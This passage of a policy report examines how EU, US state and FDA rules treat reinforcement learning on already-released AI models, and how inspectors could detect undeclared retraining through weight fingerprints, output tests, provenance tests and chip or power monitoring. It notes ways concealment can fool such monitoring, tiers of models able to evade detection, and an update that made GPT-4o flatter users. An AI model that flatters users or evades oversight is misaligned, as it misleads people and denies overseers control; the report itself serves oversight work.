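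Providers have a reason to describe their plans broadly. Schnurr calls the scope of the initial assessment a "strategic choice" because it determines how much reassessment will be necessary later. In an extreme case, a provider might write that it "may use reinforcement learning to improve the system", which describes almost any run and gives an assessor nothing to test. This should not be enough, since the Act requires a detailed description and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

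It would be more defensible to specify the tasks, the grader, the tools the model may use and the results that would stop a release. The provider can't predict exactly what RL will do, but it can promise not to release a model that falls outside set limits, and it can test more than the skill it is trying to improve.

Retraining one system under a good plan may still cause problems in another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, one that advises on anaesthetics and one that watches for complications afterwards. The first vendor retrains its model under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The other two vendors had validated their systems on the old scores, so the one that watches for complications may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it. It may be that none of the three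 systems has undergone a substantial modification.

### The American model for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with planned changes. Under a 2022 law, it can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. FDA guidance, first finalised in December 2024, sets out three parts for a plan covering an AI device. The last column below applies them to the recruitment system as an illustration, since the FDA does not regulate hiring.

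| Part of the plan | What the FDA expects | What the screening vendor might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify | Yearly RL on new applications for the same kinds of job, with no new tools |
| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with criteria set beforehand | A test set kept out of training, a minimum accuracy, a maximum gap between groups, and a way to restore the old model |
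| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the protocol controls the risks | How a new grader could favour some applicants, and which test would reveal it |

The device has to keep its intended use. If an update fails the tests in the protocol, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A significant change to the plan itself generally needs a new FDA review.

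In 2019 the FDA published a hypothetical case that illustrates the limits. Software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its manufacturer has a plan to retrain it to reduce false alarms. An update that reduces false alarms falls within the plan. But if the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the plan doesn't cover offering that as a feature. The same reasoning would exclude the recruitment system that learned to email applicants, however well it performed.

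An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for later modifications. The full text of such a plan normally stays confidential, but the FDA recommends that the public summary describe the planned changes, the tests they must pass and how users will learn about an update.

The main advantage of the American approach over the EU exception, at least for recruitment systems, is that someone other than the manufacturer reads the plan before it takes effect. A screening vendor in the EU writes its own plan, approves it and later decides whether an update falls within it. An unreasonably broad plan might go unnoticed until an authority investigated. The American approach is slower, needs expert reviewers and works best for a product with one well-defined use, which a frontier model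 does not have.

### When the rules start to apply

None of these EU duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply to the listed uses, including recruitment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. As of October 2026, only one of the necessary standards, on quality management, had been published, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing.

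In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission promised guidelines during 2026 on what counts as a substantial modification. They do not appear to have come out by early December. The draft guidelines from May cover only which systems are high-risk.

Schnurr would like the missing guidelines to list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as existing EU guidance on medical software does. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has a very similar definition and could also serve as a guide. Schnurr describes draft guidance under that law with a test for whether an update makes new attacks possible or changes the likelihood of known ones, and with worked examples of updates that do and do not count. The Commission has published guidance for manufacturers on the law, announced in *Commission publishes new guidance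 to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. For RL, the most useful example would be a model that gains no new function but becomes much more reliable at working unsupervised.

### Systems already on the market

A high-risk system that is on the market before the high-risk rules apply to it can stay there without a conformity assessment until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type of system, so a vendor that sells a screening system to one retailer in November 2027 can sell the same system to others in 2029 without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

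A recital of the original Act treats a significant change of this kind as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. RL that altered who gets shortlisted could therefore end the exemption, and the vendor would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. This is stricter than the transition for general-purpose models, which the Commission allows to continue however much the original developer retrains the model.

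Only changes made from the start date onwards count. A vendor could finish a large round of agentic RL in November 2027, release the result and then leave the design unchanged, and the Act would not require a conformity assessment of the new agent. Vendors that want to keep improving an old system cannot argue that the training was foreseen in its initial conformity assessment, because the system never had one. Some may therefore put off useful updates, including ones that would make the rankings fairer.

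## What do United States laws require when a released model is modified?

The United States has no national law on modified AI models, but California has had a state law since January 2026. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. New York's similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An Illinois law also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

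### How California counts later training

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must count the operations from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

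Later RL can therefore bring a model under the law. If a developer trained a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and then used 2% more for RL, the total would be about 1.01 × 10^26. The statute has no detailed rules for counting the operations in an RL run, but its phrase "computing for" RL seems broad enough to include generating the model's attempts as well as updating its weights.

The 10^26 threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and most of the models that outsiders are known to have retrained are far below it. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of the threshold. Composer 2, which Cursor built by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, is very probably below it too. Even counting Cursor's training, it would reach 10^26 only if Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on about 130 trillion tokens, almost nine times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

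Once a model's training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, adding more has no legal effect by itself. The developer's duty to report depends on whether the new version is "substantially modified", so a week of RL could require a report even though doubling the total compute might not.

### Who decides what "substantially modified" means

SB 53 mostly lets developers decide when a modified model requires disclosures. Each *large* frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The statute does not define "substantially modified" or set a minimum amount of modification. It also does not specify whether a developer should compare an update with the previous version or with the last version it reported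 on, so a series of small updates might never require a report.

A law firm's compliance guide, JD Supra's *California SB 53*, advises developers to define substantial modification in their internal policies and to consider fine-tuning and RL. A large developer also has to publish its method.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's framework under SB 53. It does not define a substantial modification. The closest it comes is a commitment to update a model's report if something has materially undermined OpenAI's reasons for accepting the model's risks. One of its examples is a material change in capabilities "through further post-training". But this commitment covers only models subject to the EU AI Act, and it closely follows the EU's Code of Practice.

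For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model, but that wording does not require it to run any.

The EU commitment probably benefits Californians too, since OpenAI sells many of the same models in both places. But if OpenAI kept a model out of the EU, the passage on further post-training would not apply to it. California's attorney general could argue that the framework omits something the statute requires, and OpenAI could answer that the passage on updates meets that requirement.

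OpenAI could base a proper definition of "substantial modification" on its existing framework, which sorts models into three tiers by their risk of escaping human control. A model in the first tier reliably completes well-defined coding tasks. A model in the second completes complex software projects from start to finish and can reliably evade detection. OpenAI could count any update that moves a model up a tier as a substantial modification. This would cover the largest effects of agentic RL, but it could miss large improvements within a tier, and OpenAI calls most of the tiers exploratory.

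Anthropic's framework for SB 53 also ranks capabilities in tiers. The company's short announcement of the framework includes no test for a substantial modification. Anthropic's proposals for a federal law call for developers to update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", but don't define the phrase.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their other retesting triggers in voluntary policies, Anthropic's in its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the basis for practices that go beyond the legal requirements. A company can change a voluntary policy more freely than a framework the law requires it to follow.

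SB 53 gives large developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its own framework. A developer that promised a new report after any ten-point gain on an agent benchmark would risk a penalty each time it failed to issue one. If it had promised only to use its judgment, a violation would be much harder to prove.

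### What the report contains, and when one has appeared

A frontier developer must publish its transparency report before or when it releases the model, but does not need the state's approval. Every frontier developer has to list its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A report with only these items could be identical before and after a round of agentic RL.

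Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Agentic RL bears most directly on the last two. If a model became much better at office work, the case for a new report would be weaker, even if the model could now work unsupervised.

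A system card can serve as the report. OpenAI published one with new cybersecurity tests when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, so at least one incremental release has come with a new report since the law took effect. OpenAI did not have to decide whether the agent was new or substantially modified, because both require the same report. The release therefore gives little evidence of how OpenAI would treat an update without a new version number, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

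The release also led the Midas Project, a watchdog group, to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, Fortune (2026) reported. The group claimed that OpenAI had failed to keep its own safety commitments, which SB 53 had made binding. OpenAI rejected the claim. The dispute was about how OpenAI had handled the model's risks, not a missing report.

A developer that retrains a model only for its own staff does not have to issue a transparency report, because SB 53 treats a model as deployed only when a third party can use it. A large developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

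### The outsider who retrains a frontier model

SB 53 has no separate rule for a company that trains someone else's model. Whether the company has duties depends on whether it is a frontier developer, which the law defines as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold.

On the natural reading, a company is a frontier developer only if it used more than 10^26 operations itself, so an outsider that downloads a frontier model and adds 2% more compute would not qualify. The opposite reading has some support, because the rule for counting compute includes the original run as well as later training. But it would make a frontier developer of a student who trained a downloaded frontier model for an afternoon. A court would probably reject that reading, because California's legislature said in the act that it wanted to avoid burdening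 smaller companies behind the frontier.

The original developer doesn't have to report on the outsider's version either, because it isn't deploying that version. A heavily modified frontier model could therefore go on sale without anyone reporting on it. The same could happen if an outsider's training took a model from just below 10^26 operations to just above.

Even if a small outsider counts as a frontier developer, with revenue below $500 million it would have to publish only the short report, without any test results. The state could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to publish that report, because the act provides civil penalties only for large developers.

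### SB 1047 had a rule for modifiers

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that dealt with outsiders explicitly. State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). In its final form, it had one pair of thresholds for original developers and another for those who fine-tuned an existing model:

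| | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new covered model | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million |
| Fine-tuning a covered model into a new one | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | More than $10 million |

A company had to meet both conditions in its row of the table. An outside company that met both became the developer of a new covered model and took on all of a developer's duties, including writing a safety protocol, testing the model before release and hiring an outside auditor every year. The bill described fine-tuning as adjusting the model's weights by exposing it to additional data, a definition that would probably have included RL.

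If a modification fell below those thresholds, the modified model was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care that it did not cause critical harm. The developer's testing had to address "post-training modifications" that others might make after release. In the bill, this term covered fine-tuning, removing safeguards and giving the model new tools.

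The bill would have made the original developer responsible for small changes, which it could try to predict, and the modifier responsible for large ones, which it had the money to test. This division is sensible for a closed model but would have been a heavy burden on a developer that published its weights. That developer would have had to anticipate every modification made with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, roughly nine times the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's adversarial training of gpt-oss in 2025 was the sort of test the bill would have encouraged, but it used far less compute than that limit.

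Amendments to the bill, described by the California State Assembly in mid-2024, would also have allowed a state body to update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027, in case the numbers in the definition became outdated.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the rule for fine-tuners. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and the ones that became law mostly require what the industry already does.

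### New York copies the trigger but can add to it

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. Its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same 10^26 threshold, the same sentence about counting RL, and the same duty to report on a "substantially modified" model. It also leaves developers to define that phrase in their frameworks.

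New York's law differs in requiring a large developer to describe its method "in detail". OpenAI's current framework would be harder to defend under that wording. The state's attorney general can also seek larger penalties for repeated violations, up to $3 million for each one after the first.

More importantly, New York has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. The office could define a substantial modification itself, or require developers to report more about updates. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, and this review does not include the meaning of "substantially modified."

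New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the office. Retraining a model does not by itself require a new statement, because the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its models. A developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office opened its registration portal on 10 November and that a week later the attorney general announced an enforcement unit, which was still hiring. The law is not yet in force, so no model update can have led to a report under it.

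New York's definition of a frontier developer treats outside companies the same way California's does. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's definition as excluding companies that only use, host or build applications on other people's models (*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). That reading doesn't settle whether the definition covers a company that retrains the weights, because retraining goes beyond those activities.

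Like SB 1047, an early version of the RAISE Act would have required developers to consider modification before release. The text the New York State Senate published in 2025 required a developer's testing procedure to assess whether others could misuse or modify the model. The amended RAISE Act and SB 53 have no such requirement. Both require developers to secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification, but this does not prevent modification once the weights are public.

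### The federal framework is unpublished

In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order and the export controls together amount to a licensing system in practice.

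The government has not published the terms of its AI testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers later training of a released model. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The framework might treat a retrained version as a new release, or it might cover only models from a new pre-training run.

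The government may look at incremental versions of models. Lawfare reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6, a point release in an existing series, at the government's request. But this was a single request, which doesn't establish a rule, and the version number isn't enough to tell how the model was made.

The export-control action shows that the Commerce Department can act against a model that is already on sale, so it would not need a rule triggered by retraining to act against a modified one. But this power is discretionary, so it does not establish when a developer must have a retrained model checked. It would also do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

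Congress could replace the state laws. According to CSIS, the government's stated goal is a federal framework that would override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### Two per cent more compute under each rule

Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million has released a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Someone then adds agentic RL that uses 2% as many operations, or 4 × 10^24. This run would be very large compared with the published cases, using more operations than all of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training and over 300 times as many as the DeepSWE run. It would cost about $6.4 million at $2 per chip-hour and 35% of an H100's peak speed, though the actual cost would probably be higher.

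| Rule | The original developer adds the RL | An outsider adds the RL |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | New report if the model is "substantially modified" by the developer's own test | Probably no duties |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, unless New York writes its own definition | Probably no duties |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Duties continue and cover the new version | No developer's duties for the outsider; the original developer stays responsible |
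| Federal voluntary framework | Unknown, as the terms are unpublished | Unknown |
| Export controls | The government may act, but there is no published trigger for retraining | The same |

Under SB 53, if the original developer's framework treats a large gain in autonomous work as a substantial modification, the developer must publish a new report after such a gain, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If the framework doesn't address such gains, the attorney general would have to argue from the ordinary meaning of "substantial modification". The developer's own measurements from the training run would be the best evidence, but the public may never see them.

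The outsider's run is only 4% of SB 53's compute threshold on the natural reading. It would also have fallen below SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 15% of this model's original compute. For a model that had only just reached 10^26 operations, the SB 1047 threshold would have been 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's one-third.

That share would have shrunk as models grew. For an original model trained with 1.5 × 10^27 operations, the outsider would have become a developer by adding 3 × 10^25 operations, which is 2% of the original and would cost about $48 million at the same prices. Under the EU criterion, the outsider could add 16 times as much before becoming a provider.

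## Could an inspector detect reinforcement learning that was not declared?

Most of the EU and US rules depend on companies reporting their own training. If a company retrained a model and told nobody, an inspector would want to answer three questions, each requiring different evidence: whether the weights had changed, whether RL had changed them, and whether the RL was agentic.

| What the inspector wants to know | Best evidence | What could mislead the inspector |
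|---|---|---|
| Have the weights changed? | A fingerprint of the weights from the initial check | Converting the file to another format also changes the fingerprint |
| Did RL change them? | The developer's training records | Imitation can improve a model in similar ways |
| Was the RL agentic? | The tasks, tools and graders used in training | A model can also learn to use tools by imitation |

### Comparing two sets of weights

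An inspector who took a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights at the initial check can detect any later change with near certainty. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a standard program calculates from a whole file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits however large the file is. Changing one weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same fingerprint. The inspector doesn't need to keep a copy of the weights, which developers would be reluctant to hand over. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 is about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a computer that reads a gigabyte per second could fingerprint it in about 22 minutes.

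A new fingerprint proves that the file has changed, but not why. Developers often round weights to fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, and this changes the fingerprint as completely as a month of RL would. The fingerprint must also cover any adapter that the service loads alongside the main weights, and the inspector needs some assurance that customers are using the fingerprinted file.

An inspector who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other. The size of the difference is a poor guide, since RL can transform a model's behaviour while changing few weights. The mathematical form of the difference is not yet a reliable sign of RL either, because findings differ. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes RL made were not low-rank, but *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites work by Wei and colleagues in which the changes were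 close to rank one, the simplest form possible. The two teams may have studied different models or measured rank differently.

An inspector can learn more from the model's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the numbers a model computes as it reads text, before and after the model was trained on a narrow subject. An AI agent given the differences could identify what the training had been for. This worked even when the final model was compared with its pre-trained base, so the agent could distinguish the narrow training from ordinary post-training. But the models had learned from documents, not through RL, and more varied training leaves much fainter traces.

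*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) offers a possible way to tell RL from imitation. The researchers used a crosscoder, a tool that separates the internal features two models share from those found in only one. Supervised fine-tuning created many new features and eliminated some old ones, while RL created few and mostly strengthened existing ones. If an inspector found that a model had improved greatly but had few new features, that would be weak evidence of RL, because a short round of imitation might also add few features, and two runs of the same training can differ by chance.

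The closest thing to a test for agentic RL comes from a 2026 study by Shportko and colleagues (also cited in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*), which used crosscoders to locate tool-use features that RL had added to a model. However, finding such features in a model known to have had this training is easier than proving that an unknown model had it.

### Comparing answers from outside

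An inspector without the weights can still send prompts to a service, as any customer can. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. It counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

distance = average matches within set A + average matches within set B − 2 × average matches between A and B

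If both sets come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. Suppose answers of 50 tokens match in 9 places on average within each set, but in only 6 places between the sets. The distance is then 9 + 9 − (2 × 6) = 6. The test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a distance that large, and reports a difference if that probability is below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

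Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models with rounded weights or a hidden watermark in their text. It also detected fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more than half the time after only 42 small updates. The prompts came from Wikipedia, but the test worked when the fine-tuning had been on computer code, which is useful to an inspector who doesn't know what a company has trained its model to do.

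The team then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The test could not show whether a company had retrained the model, rounded its weights or run it with different settings. An inspector who tested an unchanged service every day would also get about 18 false alarms a year, assuming a 5% false-alarm rate per test.

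Some services also reveal the probability the model gave each token, which lets an inspector detect much smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports detecting a single step of fine-tuning this way, at a fraction of the cost of other methods. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a cheap method that uses only the first token of each answer. The method is meant to detect any change, including those caused by further RL, fine-tuning, compression or a new system prompt.

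A test of outputs can't even prove that a model's weights have changed, because a new system prompt can change the model's answers without changing its weights. Daily testing would probably have flagged both the update that made GPT-4o flatter users and the new system prompt that OpenAI first used to correct it.

A test that finds no change also proves little. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, and warns that passing does not certify that a reseller is providing the right model. The test covers only the prompts the inspector tried, so an agent could answer Wikipedia prompts much as before yet have become far better at using a computer.

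### Finding out where a model came from

When a company doesn't name its base model, as was initially the case with Cursor's Composer 2, a provenance test can look for evidence of it in the model's answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave a suspect model and a possible base model the same random prompts and counted how often they chose the same next token. They concluded that one derived from the other if the two agreed significantly more often than the suspect model agreed with any of several unrelated models.

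The researchers tried this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Between 90% and 95% of the pairs the test identified were genuine, and it found 80% to 90% of all genuine pairs. Heavy modification weakens the test. Composer 2 would be a hard case because Cursor trained it heavily and it has about 260 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

The original developer can use information that others lack. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the order of a model's training data, since later examples leave stronger traces than earlier ones. A suspect model whose behaviour correlates with that order very probably derives from that training run. *Stemma* (2026) needs token probabilities from the original model but only ordinary text from the suspect. It assumes that the provider has not adapted the suspect model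 or its interface to defeat the test.

A positive result shows that two models are related. This would help an inspector identify which company's documentation and safety tests are relevant, but it would not distinguish a copy that had been through months of RL from one whose weights had only been rounded.

### Signs of reinforcement learning in the answers

RL often makes a model's answers more uniform on the tasks it practised. Researchers measure this with entropy:

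H = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* is the probability of each possible next token. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the loss of entropy to judge whether a model had practised a given question in RL. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) needs only the text of several answers, and looks for reasoning that follows nearly the same path each time.

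These tests were designed to detect benchmark questions that had leaked into training. An inspector could use them with public collections of agent tasks, and a clear positive result would be direct evidence of RL on those tasks. But the inspector has to guess which tasks were used, and companies such as Cursor write many of their own. Another difficulty, according to *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025), is that questions the model could already answer well leave only a weak trace.

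Somebody who expects a company to train on their data can plant test material in it beforehand. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) tested this on 100 models, half of which had been trained on the planted material with RL. The method flagged 67% of those models on one dataset and 60% on the other, while wrongly flagging up to 10% of the rest. Because half the models had been trained on the material, 87% of the flags on the first dataset were correct. If only one model in 20 had been, the same error rates would make about 74% of flags wrong. A flag may therefore be enough reason to question a company, but not to fine it.

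An inspector could test for agentic RL from outside by giving the model tools and repeating the agent benchmarks from the initial check. A large gain would show that the model had become a better agent, which may matter more to public safety than how it happened. But RL might not be the cause. Microsoft's Mage model, for example, gained most of its skill at computer tasks through imitation.

### Monitoring the chips

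In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring chips to verify that developers follow rules on large training runs. The chips would occasionally record the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training. An inspector could then compare the two and repeat parts of the training to see whether doing so produced the recorded weights.

Researchers have since tested whether simpler measurements can distinguish training from inference, the ordinary work of answering users:

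| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings per second from each chip, such as power and temperature | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false positives |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Electric current to one Nvidia H200 chip, for five seconds | 97% accuracy at separating training, inference and other work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a whole data centre, for five minutes | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |
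| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Traffic between two machines | About 100,000 times as much in training as in inference |

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) covered the widest range of hardware, with 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised runs of a kind the software hadn't seen before. The method also needs chips that the owner can't make report false readings. The method in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) avoids this problem by using a separate probe, but the inspector would need physical access to the machines.

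Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect training from regular changes in power use. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the power rises and falls about once a second. The most effective form of concealment they tried still failed in 87% of runs within a day, and in a small experiment it required 93% more compute to reach the same result. In a second paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same team concludes that power readings only weakly limit how much computation an uncooperative operator could hide.

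These detection rates come mainly from conventional training and fine-tuning. RL is harder to recognise because the model spends much of the run generating attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured two RL workloads in which generating attempts took 49% and 58% of the time. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) describes systems that generate attempts on one group of machines and update the weights on another. An inspector who measured only the first group would see activity much like a chatbot service's. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek alternates between the two jobs on the same machines, so inspectors can't rely on a single pattern.

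An inspector may still be able to distinguish RL from serving customers, because the machines that write the attempts need new weights after each update, while a chatbot server can keep the same weights for months. DeepSWE made about 200 updates in six days, or one every 43 minutes. Sending a machine a full 64-gigabyte copy of its 32-billion-parameter model at each update would average about 25 megabytes per second. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured about 10 kilobytes per second between machines during inference and proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second. They used only four chips, and nobody seems to have tested the limit on RL.

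Even a perfect training detector would often be of little use here, because developers legally train new models in their data centres all the time, and an alarm would not show whether a particular released model was being retrained. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rate, 10,000 chips all doing inference would also produce about 300 false alerts at any moment, though an inspector could make the detector less sensitive.

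Most monitoring proposals also concern much larger projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers the use of thousands of chips for several months. The DeepSWE and R1-Zero runs were far smaller and took about a week each. A cloud company could look for training on the chips it rents out, but it would find a great many harmless fine-tuning jobs.

### Checking declared work instead

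An inspector could instead require the operator to account for everything its chips do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes proposed hardware that could directly verify claims about a training run, including how much RL was performed. The hardware is still at an early stage of design.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that fingerprints all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the data itself. An inspector can later pick records at random and have a secure facility repeat the computation to see whether the declared model gives the recorded answer. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one in *k* checks is

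1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in 1,000 were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If the operator had secretly replaced the declared weights with retrained ones, many answers should fail the check. Checking is difficult in practice because the same model can give slightly different results for the same prompt on different hardware. The team has designed the device but not yet built it.

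*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as both change. This is a reason to prefer checking declared work over trying to recognise training from power use or network traffic.

### What the law lets inspectors demand

The inspector could answer all three questions much better from training records than from any of these measurements. An RL log normally shows when the run took place, which weights it started from, how the score rose, and which tasks, tools and graders the developer used. The inspector can check the log by comparing the fingerprint of the last saved weights with that of the model in service.

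Only the European Commission can enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand a provider's technical documentation, and any other information it needs to assess compliance, under Article 91 of the AI Act. That documentation must already describe the training methods and compute, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption. The Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

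If the information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. The article doesn't mention weights, but "other technical means" seems broad enough to include them. The Commission would still need a reason to evaluate the model, which an inexpensive test of the model's outputs could provide.

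Evaluators embedded in a company could notice a new training run while it was happening if they had an employee's access to the training systems. Their access would depend on what the company had agreed to show them. An evaluator who sees only finished models before release could detect little more than a customer with early access could.

An inspector could learn about undeclared training from employees, who already know about it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews simpler and closer to ready than the technical methods, though how well they work depends on how many employees know about the training and how loyal those employees are to the company. The AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff at frontier developers. But retraining a model is usually legal,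 and an employee may not know whether a particular run required a new report.

The Commission's powers under Articles 91 and 92 apply to providers. A company that retrains downloaded weights but stays below the one-third criterion can argue that it isn't a provider and refuse to answer, even though the Commission may need its records to prove that it is. For now, outsiders mostly learn about such training when companies choose to disclose it. The DeepSWE team published results it was proud of, but a company with less flattering results could keep quiet.

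## Which rule for renewed checks would catch this training, and at what cost?

An inspector who knows that a company has retrained a model still needs a trigger, the condition that makes a renewed check compulsory. Lawyers and researchers have proposed several, and four cases bring out the differences between them:

- **A small update by the developer:** OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users.
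- **A customer's tool-use training:** a software company trains an agent with its own tools through a fine-tuning service, as Cognition did with about 1,000 examples.
- **Heavy RL on open weights:** Cursor's Composer 2, whose further training took about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used for the original model.
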